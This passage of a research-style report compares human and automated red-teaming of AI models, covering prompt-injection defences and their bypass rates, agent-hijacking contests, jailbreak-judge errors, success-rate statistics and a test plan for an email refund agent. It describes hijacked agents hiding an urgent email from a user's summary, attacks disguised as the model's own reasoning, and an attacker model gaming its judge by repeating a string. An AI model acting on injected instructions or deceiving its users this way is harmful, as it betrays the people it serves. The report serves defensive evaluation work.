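| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% | No separate figure |
| Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | About 90% | No separate figure |
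| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test task to detect tampering | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) | Not tested |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time in altered form and compares | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence | 0.0% to 2.4% |

The last two columns count different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The human figures are ranges because contestants faced each defence on several models. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, so the 0.0% rates are presumably very small numbers rounded down.

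Most of these defences scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests, which used fixed or weak attacks. The automated attacks were enough to overturn those results. People did not attack four of the defences, so the evidence that those four fail comes only from automated attacks.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search had attacked. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries for each. The other nine are the clearest evidence in any of these studies of something that people found and software missed. The contestants also had less information, because they didn't know whether a defence was present, while the search received the filters' confidence scores.

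However, the search had one run at each scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's advantage may therefore come as much from its size as from human creativity, and an organisation that hires three testers for an afternoon is unlikely to match it. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help the search considerably, because its results varied so much from one run to the next.

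In the wider tests, the automated search was least successful against the model GPT-5 Mini and the filter PIGuard. With spotlighting in place, it succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% on GPT-5 Mini. People probably added the most against targets that were already hard to break.

### Combining attacks from people and machines

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what each source of attacks adds to the other. Its automated system keeps a library of attack methods and uses language models to choose and combine them. The library starts with four methods that the researchers class as human. An AI agent then reads recent research papers and adds eight more.

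Against Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open models, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only the human methods, 78% with only the agent's additions and 82% with both. Zhou and colleagues give the combined figure as 86% once in their text but as 82% in two tables, so 82% is probably correct.

The gain from combining the two is small. If this test used the same 240 harmful requests as the main experiment, the difference between 78% and 82% is about ten requests, which could easily be chance. The full library was also larger than either part, so some of the improvement might have come from simply having more methods, whoever devised them.

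The "human" and "agent" methods also differ less than their labels suggest. Software carried out all the attacks, and no person adapted one in response to the target. One of the four human methods is a program in which a language model rewrites prompts, and several of the agent's additions came from papers written by people. The experiment is some evidence that a more varied library helps an automated attacker, but it doesn't test human red-teamers.

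### Attacks that carry over to other models

The public contest that CAISI helped to analyse had no automated attackers, but it shows how many successful attacks a crowd can find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan hosted the three-week contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes.

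The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of one message. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

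Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the more capable models weren't reliably safer.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on other models too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to beat a well-defended model, an attack has to exploit a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses.

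One competition participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Such a find matters far more than 63 unrelated successes because it points to a flaw that several developers need to fix. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, competitions are particularly useful for studying models that already resist known attacks. CAISI planned to use data from this competition to improve its own security measurements.

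The transfer figures for Opus 4.5 come from only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. It is also unclear from this contest whether software would have missed the same attacks. Software did make the follow-up possible, because the reruns came to about 39,000 tests, far more than people could sensibly do by hand.

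### Stronger attackers in 2026

OpenAI has since tried its own automated attackers on scenarios from that contest. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) first used GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. It roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test drafts on the target.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack, succeeded in far more scenarios. During training it attacked a varied group of models while they were learning to resist it, so it had to keep finding new weaknesses. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest training runs of this kind. The contest's goals and settings differed from those in training, so GPT-Red wasn't just repeating what it had practised.

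This undermines the 2025 conclusion by Nasr and colleagues that people were often more successful attackers than software. That is no longer a safe assumption for prompt injection. Automation's advantage on tasks like Crucible's has probably grown. GPT-Red doesn't change the findings on transfer between models, although the models in that contest are no longer the newest.

Purpura and colleagues cite another older result, in which human panels did far better than the automated methods of the time at attacks that develop over a conversation. Developers have since built software for such attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that one of these methods, Crescendo, reached a 100% success rate against the model Llama Scout in tests of harmful content and of fairness and bias. We can't tell from this result how people would have done against the same model, but it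 makes the earlier gap a poor guide to how human and automated attacks compare now.

OpenAI's comparison has weaknesses too. The company built the attacker and reported its results. In training, GPT-Red was often given the probability the target model assigned to each piece of text, which contestants on a public website presumably were not. The human results also came from an open contest in which skill and effort varied widely. Most importantly, the comparison is between totals, so it doesn't show whether people succeeded in any scenarios where GPT-Red failed. Such cases would justify keeping people on the team even if GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios overall.

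Developers still seem to want human attackers. Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026, with NIST's centre as a partner, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty for prompt injection that Beam's developer, Reflection, was sponsoring with other AI companies.

### Breadth and novelty

Software can cover more subjects than a human team can practically cover. AutoRedTeamer produced test cases for 314 categories of risk from little more than their names. In three broader categories, Zhou and colleagues found that its successful prompts varied in meaning about as widely as a set curated by people. But prompts on 300 subjects may all exploit the same weakness, so this variety is only weak evidence that the system found many different flaws.

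Automated attackers that adapt to their target have had particular trouble producing varied attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that earlier ones found successful attacks within only a limited range of meaning. Rewarding an attacker for success encourages it to repeat what worked, so Wallace and colleagues made diversity an explicit goal for GPT-Red. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although it was allowed 800.

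A large group doesn't guarantee breadth either. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdsourced attacks can follow a template and add little coverage. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into just 27 strategies, and they think a small number of skilled participants had an outsized effect on the results. Recruiting a few people who think differently from one another may be better than recruiting many who have read the same advice online.

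The claims about novelty are stronger than the evidence. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red discovers novel strategies, and their example is an attack that passes off forged text as the target's own reasoning. GPT-Red's version may be more elaborate, but contestants had already used the general idea in 2025, when it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies.

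The claim that people find original attacks is not much better supported. Two of the three most successful strategies in the contest were forms of social engineering that researchers had already described. Mulla and colleagues credit human intuition for a manual attack that worked on its twelfth attempt, and they suggest that software would have struggled to find it, but they didn't test this.

### Speed

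The median time to solve a Crucible challenge was 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of the two medians is 7.7. They also give a manual solution time of 167 minutes for the popcorn challenge, although their results for each challenge show no manual solutions to it. They report that people were faster at systematic exploration, even though they say elsewhere that this kind of task suits automation.

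The overall direction is probably right because, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. Their reported medians therefore largely compare people on easy challenges with programs on hard ones.

Comparing the methods by number of queries gives a slightly different result from comparing them by time. In the 29 shared scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that the contestants as a group needed fewer queries than the automated search, and the best contestants used as few as 50. When the search succeeded, its median was between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. People write each attempt more slowly, though, so fewer queries needn't mean less time or money. The gap in queries may also be closing. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeds more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of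 tries at the target.

### Specialist knowledge, culture and context

None of these studies tests whether specialists find harms in their own field that software misses. NIST's advice to use experts in medicine or biotechnology is sensible but rests on judgement. A doctor, for example, may recognise the danger in a fluent answer about drug doses that an AI judge does not flag.

Software can benefit from knowledge of the target. The search broke the MELON defence in 76% of cases without details of how it worked, and in 95% with them. A human expert could perhaps pass knowledge to an attacker model in the same way, as written instructions, at least where the expert can put it into words.

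Giving people an AI assistant may not automatically combine human and AI strengths. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), contestants at a live event used an AI assistant to solve security puzzles. Afterwards, they expected less of AI and were less willing to use it in future competitions. They weren't attacking an AI system, so the study is only loosely comparable to AI red-teaming.

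Intuitively, human testers should have the greatest advantage in finding harms that depend on culture or context, but there is almost no direct evidence for this. Purpura and colleagues mention that GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training text, because its safety training hadn't covered them. Software can look for that weakness by translating prompts, but this only tests whether known harms are possible in another language and won't reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

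Automated tests for bias have a similar limit. Crescendo's perfect score on fairness and bias shows that software can provoke answers that a judge counts as biased, but the score excludes any bias the judge fails to detect. Suppose the museum's chatbot describes a sacred object as a curiosity. A visitor from the community that made the object would probably see the problem at once, while an attacker model and its judge could run for hours without flagging it. That is a good reason to include such visitors in the test, but the benefit is untested until someone compares the two methods on harms of this kind.

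## When can human and automated success rates be compared?

A reader can compare a human team's success rate with an attacker model's only if both attempted the same test cases against the same version of the target, with comparable resources and the same definition of success. Published figures rarely meet these conditions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are accurate. Human and automated rates often meet neither condition. They liken the usual mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but a doctor couldn't use them to choose between the treatments.

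### Attempts and test cases

People usually make fewer attempts than software but take more care over each one. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose an expert succeeds in 30% of attempts on the museum's chatbot and tries each quiz question three times. The expert's chance of extracting a given answer is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. An attacker model succeeds in only 2% of its attempts but makes 100 of them per question, so its chance is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The expert is 15 times as successful per attempt, yet the attacker model extracts more answers. Comparing the expert's 30% with the attacker model's 87% would mix a success rate per attempt with a success rate per question.

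Even within a single contest, the success rate depends on which attempts the organisers count. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack. An attacker model that sends every attempt to the judge doesn't filter this way, so it is fairer to compare its rate with the 3.2%.

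*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which the gap was even wider. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and roughly 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Yet participants produced every forbidden behaviour on every model, so the success rate per behaviour was 100%.

Researchers make the same mistake when they compare automated attacks with each other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 answers to each harmful request, and the study counted a success if the best one passed. The second method generated only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

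Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. With the model set to give highly varied answers, the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. An automated red-teamer should therefore have to outperform repeated plain requests before its success is credited to clever attacks.

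Changing the budget of answers per request can even reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a story. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 answers per request and the story method got one. When both could use up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the answer budget may not explain the whole reversal.

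### Why repeated attempts fall short of the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 under the centre's earlier name, shows how wrong that assumption can be. The centre's staff used AgentDojo, a public framework for hijacking tests, to attack agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

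The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. So if an organiser gives software a list of old attacks and lets people invent new ones, the difference in their results will largely reflect how well the attacks suit the target. The test on held-back tasks is worth copying because it measures how reliably a finished attack works, whether a person or software devised it.

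The centre also tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so the formula predicts a success rate of practically 100%.

Differences between tasks could explain the shortfall. Suppose an attack works 71% of the time on four tasks and never on the fifth. The average success rate for a single attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts on each task, the attack has almost certainly worked on the first four but not on the fifth, so the average is 80%. The real results were surely less simple, but CAISI did find that attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others. Evaluators should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

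Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary benchmarks. Two agents with the same accuracy may differ greatly if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. The comment describes running every task five times and recommends that evaluators report how much the results for each task vary. In red-teaming, reporting this variation would show whether more attempts are likely to help.

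In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is then about 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*), where *C* and *α* depend on the shape of the curve.

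In one of their simulations, *α* is 0.4 and *C* is about 1.69, giving an average success chance of 9% per attempt. The simple formula predicts that over 99.9% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts. The formula from Feng and colleagues predicts about 73%, because many requests have a chance close to zero. Using 100 real attempts per request, their best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points. They also found that an attack method that was weaker than another on a single attempt had the higher success rate by 15 attempts, so the rate at one number of attempts is a poor guide to the rate at another.

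The method still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. That is reasonable for software that keeps sampling from the same source, but less so for people, who learn from each reply and may also stick with an idea that isn't working. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group neither improved much nor ran out of ideas. Some individuals could easily have done one or the other without it showing in the total.

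### Human skill and effort

Nasr and colleagues give reasons for caution in an appendix to their study of 12 defences. Contestants ranged from highly skilled to inexperienced, and many submissions may have come from beginners or from people who sent the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. An average over all submissions therefore understates what a good attacker can do.

The best contestant and the crowd as a whole are also questionable baselines. In the scenarios that both sides attacked, the crowd and its best member beat the automated search, while the two others who tried every scenario did worse than the search. An organiser has to decide which human baseline fits the threat model before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the one that supports a favoured conclusion.

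People also spread their effort unevenly. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would have been more reliable if every contestant had made the same number of attempts at each scenario. In their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter that blocks suspicious text. The filter can hardly have made the model easier to hijack, so the two challenges probably drew different people, or people tried harder at one of them.

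The contest's rules probably affected the human rates too. Shorter attacks scored more points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so contestants who had already succeeded had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which presumably failed. Contestants also had to get the agent to finish both the user's original task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues rescored the human results by the easier standard, but the contestants had been trying to meet the harder one.

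No fixed number of automated attempts is equivalent to one human attempt. Software may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person before its first success and still succeed in less time. Query counts are not enough to compare even automated methods with each other because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, some also use other models or heavy calculations between queries.

### The judge's mistakes

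Even a perfectly matched contest can give misleading rates if the judge makes mistakes. Two figures describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. If the true success rate is *p*, then:

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

A judge that is good enough to score a skilled person's few attempts can be nearly useless for scoring a program's thousands. Suppose 1% of a program's 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 failures. The observed success rate is therefore 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about 77% of the flagged successes are false. If the same judge scored the museum's expert,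 whose true success rate is 30%, only about 7% of the flagged successes would be false.

False positives also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker model makes 100 attempts at each question and never succeeds. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge will wrongly mark at least one attempt as successful on 95% of the questions. This affects people less when they read the replies and submit only the attacks that seem to have worked.

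Using the same judge for both methods doesn't solve this, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on one target, and 90% and 30% on the other. The same could happen with two kinds of attack. Some automated attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which Chouldechova and colleagues suggest may provoke garbled answers that judges mistake for successes.

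Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against the StruQ defence, it learned to score highly by repeating a string many times. The high score revealed almost nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand. In the human contest, people reviewed the submissions that contestants appealed. Contestants would presumably appeal only when the judge ruled against them, so these reviews could raise the human success rate but were unlikely to lower it.

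### How well do model judges agree with people?

Older measurements were fairly reassuring. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled possible jailbreaks with 95% agreement, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. Other judges have done worse in more recent tests.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained to judge such answers, and the other three were small general-purpose language models. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and sensitivity is defined as above. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

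| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same answers give a success rate from 3% to 53%. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three language models and tested no leading commercial model, so better judges probably exist. But an organiser who picked one of these judges without checking it could get a rate at either end of that range.

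The classifier's good score may not carry over to other attacks. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a balanced selection of these answers, the same HarmBench classifier that was 90% accurate in Gao's test was sometimes only 45% accurate. The other judges they tried were often close to chance as well. Judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong, so adding judges doesn't reliably fix this.

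These results exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By the researchers' counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) were actually harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The finding still matters for red-teaming because flagged answers count towards the success rate. In one comparison, an attack that makes a very large number of slightly varied attempts had the highest reported rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

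Simple judges can be even less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword judge that checked only for refusals, and 2.7% according to a language model that also scored the content of the answers. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is clearly not a successful attack. The study had no human labels, so it can't establish the true rate.

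Organisers can correct an observed rate if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard estimator, which amounts to rearranging the equation above:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example with 10,000 attempts, this turns the observed 3.87% back into 1%. But if the false-positive rate were 3.5% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction is therefore least reliable when the target is well defended or the judge is poor, which is also when organisers most need it.

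### What both methods should report

Before the exercise starts, a guideline would have to define success and specify the test cases, the target's version and settings, and each side's access to the target. It could then require a small set of measures from both the human team and the software.

The main measure should be the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded at equal cost, equal time and an equal number of queries. All three are necessary because a limit on queries tends to favour people, a limit on time tends to favour software, and the result at equal cost depends on wages and computing prices. The guideline should also specify whether the cost of training an attacker model counts. Rates at several budgets are much more useful than a single figure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives rates at 1, 10 and 100 queries, and the rates for most models were already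 close to 100% at 10 queries.

Organisers should also count distinct flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed attacks as duplicates only when they had identical text and targeted the same model and scenario, so a group of nearly identical attacks can still add dozens of successes to the total. One workable rule is to count two attacks as the same flaw if a single fix would stop both, although developers can't always tell until they try it.

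Results should record the severity of each attack separately from its success rate. The five tasks in CAISI's hijacking tests ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average across them gives the email and the ransom equal weight. CAISI warns that a developer should take data theft seriously even when its success rate is low. A method that finds two ways to steal files may have contributed more than one that finds 20 ways to send an unwanted email.

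Finally, both sides should report a success rate after human checking. The checkers shouldn't know whether a person or a program produced each attack, and they should apply the same written definition of success to every attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method, and the checked answers would supply the data for this.

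In the example with 10,000 attempts, people could read all 387 flagged answers and find the 90 real successes. Finding the ten that the judge missed would be much harder, because they are among 9,613 unflagged answers and a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. An organiser who can't read more should report the number of confirmed successes as a minimum.

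## Which tests should be automated, which left to people, and in what order?

Developers broadly agree that red-teaming needs both people and software, but they have published much less about how to divide the work. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) urged policymakers to fund NIST to develop common practices for red-teaming. Meanwhile, developers and evaluators have worked out their own arrangements. The four below differ mainly in whether people or software go first and in what is then passed to the other.

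### Automated screening first, then experts

Software first runs inexpensive tests across many risks, and experts then examine the areas where those tests found possible problems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended this order in AI 800-1 for measuring dangerous capabilities. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) expect better automated methods to let human red-teamers focus on the areas where they are most useful. Automation would also reduce the amount of harmful output that testers read.

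The arrangement fails when a developer treats a clean screen as proof of safety. A clean result justifies stopping only if the automated test succeeds at least as easily as a real attacker would. Suppose *p* is the chance, before testing, that a real attacker could break the target, and *s* is the chance that the screen would break it if the attacker could. If the screen raises no false alarms, then after a clean result:

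remaining chance = *p* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the museum initially estimates a 50% chance that a determined visitor could extract a quiz answer. A clean result from a strong screen (*s* = 98%) lowers that estimate to 2%. A moderate screen (*s* = 60%) lowers it to 29%, and a weak one (*s* = 10%) only to 47%, which tells the museum almost nothing.

The museum can estimate *s* by running the screen on older versions of the chatbot with known flaws. But even if the screen finds all ten of ten flaws, the museum can be 95% confident only that *s* is at least 74%. An *s* of 74% would leave a 21% chance of a successful attack. Flaws that nobody has found yet may also be harder for the screen to detect.

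The best automated attackers may now nearly meet the condition for agent hijacking. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the public hijacking contest, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But a human might still succeed where GPT-Red fails, and an organiser with a weaker attacker can't rely on GPT-Red's figures.

A test result that shows no problems also goes out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

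### Experts first, then automated tests

People can instead explore the target first and have software repeat what they found. At Anthropic, experts describe a threat and probe the model informally, then standardise their inputs as they learn what works. A language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations on them. Anthropic has used this for national security risks and election integrity.

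OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3, an image generator. Testers found gaps in areas such as misleading images and self-harm imagery. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds for GPT-4 to write more. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten prompts that broke the rules.

Starting with human testers makes the most sense when nobody knows what to measure. Red-teamers testing speech in GPT-4o found that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. Someone would have had to imagine that failure before writing an automated test for it. Once OpenAI knew about the failure, it could build evaluations that detect departures from the preset voice.

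Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes a newer version of this arrangement for AI agents. RAMPART is a free framework in which engineers write a red team's findings as tests that run on every change to an agent. The engineers own the tests and treat a failure like any other bug. When they connect a new tool or data source to the agent, they can add a safety test in the same change.

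A model's behaviour varies between runs, so RAMPART can repeat a test and pass it only if the action is safe in a minimum share of runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. This threshold should depend on how much harm a single failure could do, and 80% would be far too lenient for an agent that handles money. If the agent is safe in exactly 80% of runs and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 runs without a failure.

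The main weakness of this arrangement is that its tests check only for attacks that have already been found. Microsoft says an issue covered by a RAMPART test "never silently regresses". That is fair for the attack in the test and perhaps for close variants, but a different attack may exploit the same flaw.

Turning findings into tests also requires decisions that software can't make. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a key challenge after an exercise is deciding which examples break an existing policy. If no policy applies, the company has to write one or change what it wants the model to do. People have to agree on the right behaviour before an automated test can check for it.

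### Automated search, then human confirmation

Software can also search for flaws while people decide which findings are real and how much they matter. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated half for a browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train an automated attacker that looks for flaws before outsiders exploit them. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI responds immediately when a new class of attack succeeds. It trains updated models to resist that class and uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and safety instructions.

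People should check the results of automated attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. A reviewer should reproduce each suspected success on a fresh copy of the target, apply the written definition of success and grade the severity. At three minutes each, checking 2,000 suspected successes would take 100 hours. If software first sorted them into 80 families and people checked three from each, the work would take 12 hours, but a reviewer might miss a severe attack in a family of otherwise harmless ones.

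An automated search finds only the kinds of failure its designers reward. If they reward it for getting an agent to obey hidden instructions, it won't report that the agent is rude to a bereaved customer, so people need some time to explore on their own as well as to check what the software found.

Developers can also make a test less reliable by training on its results. Anthropic has experimented with a loop in which one model generates attacks and another is trained to resist them. If the developer measures improvement with the same attacks, the score will mostly reflect how well the model learnt those examples. The organiser should reserve whole families of attacks for testing, because reserving a random selection would leave near copies of the test attacks in the training set.

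### People steering automated tools

In the fourth arrangement, people and software work together throughout the exercise. Microsoft built PyRIT for security researchers who probe a finished system from outside. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, which gives the expert more direct control. Clarke works for Faculty, which built ARES.

An expert gives ARES a topic, such as an area of biosecurity. The tool writes opening questions, holds conversations with the target and scores each conversation for risk. It then uses the riskiest ones to choose further questions. The expert can sort the conversations by score and take over any of them at any point.

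Seven biology specialists tested two open models, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. With ARES, they generated hundreds of conversations across their sessions. With the chat window, they had a median of five conversations per session, some as long as 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' willingness to help with hazardous aims.

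More conversations give a tester more chances to see a bad one, so the higher scores may partly reflect volume. Clarke acknowledges that the setup could have raised the scores and that nobody has yet shown the approach works on models with strong safeguards. The specialists had mixed trust in the automated scores and found manual work better for creative or highly contextual questions. The trial supports using such a tool to widen a search, but it's too small to show that steering beats the other arrangements.

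Testers who start from the tool's suggestions may also never pursue their own ideas. Organisers can reduce this risk by first giving testers some time without the tool.

### A release plan for an email agent

Ahmad and colleagues find outside human testing particularly valuable when a system has new capabilities, tools or forms of interaction and no reliable benchmark exists. Testing can rely mainly on software where good evaluations already exist. Many systems need both approaches. For example, software can rerun known hijacking attacks against an agent that reads email, but no public test covers the business rules its owner has set for it.

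Suppose the museum's ticket office is about to release a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails, looks up bookings, writes replies and issues refunds. A clerk must approve any refund above $50. The most likely attacker is an outsider who emails the agent to get an undeserved refund or another customer's details.

The museum should test the whole system, including the clerk. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of red-teaming deployed agents. The testers most consistently exploited failures in human approval, the step meant to stop an agent from doing damage. In several exercises, a single outside input led to serious results, such as stolen data, without further human action. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal such chains of events.

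| Step | What software does | What people do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Nothing yet | Write the threat model and definition of success; build an isolated copy with invented customers and a dummy refund system | An outsider has checked that the copy can't reach real mail or money |
| 2. Screen | Runs known attacks, then an attacker model that adapts | Fix the obvious flaws | Easy attacks no longer work |
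| 3. Explore | Nothing, and testers don't see its earlier results | Security testers, ticket clerks and customers try the whole system | The testers have used their agreed hours |
| 4. Steer | Offers near misses and writes variants on request | The same testers follow up the promising ones | New kinds of flaw have become rare |
| 5. Confirm | Groups the suspected successes | Confirm them, grade their severity and agree on the right behaviour | Every serious flaw has a fix |
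| 6. Retest | Reruns the findings and the held-back variants | Attack the fixes | No serious flaw remains open |
| 7. Release | Reruns the tests on every change | A senior manager accepts the remaining risk | – |

The screen comes first because paying experts to find flaws that software finds in minutes would be wasteful. In step 3, the testers work without the automated results so that the results don't push everyone towards the same few ideas. In step 4, they see the attacker model's near misses. If the museum has 60 hours for testing, it might spend 30 on exploring, 15 on steering and 15 on attacking the fixes. The last 15 are easy to cut when a release is late, but without them the museum would know only that its fixes stop the old attacks.

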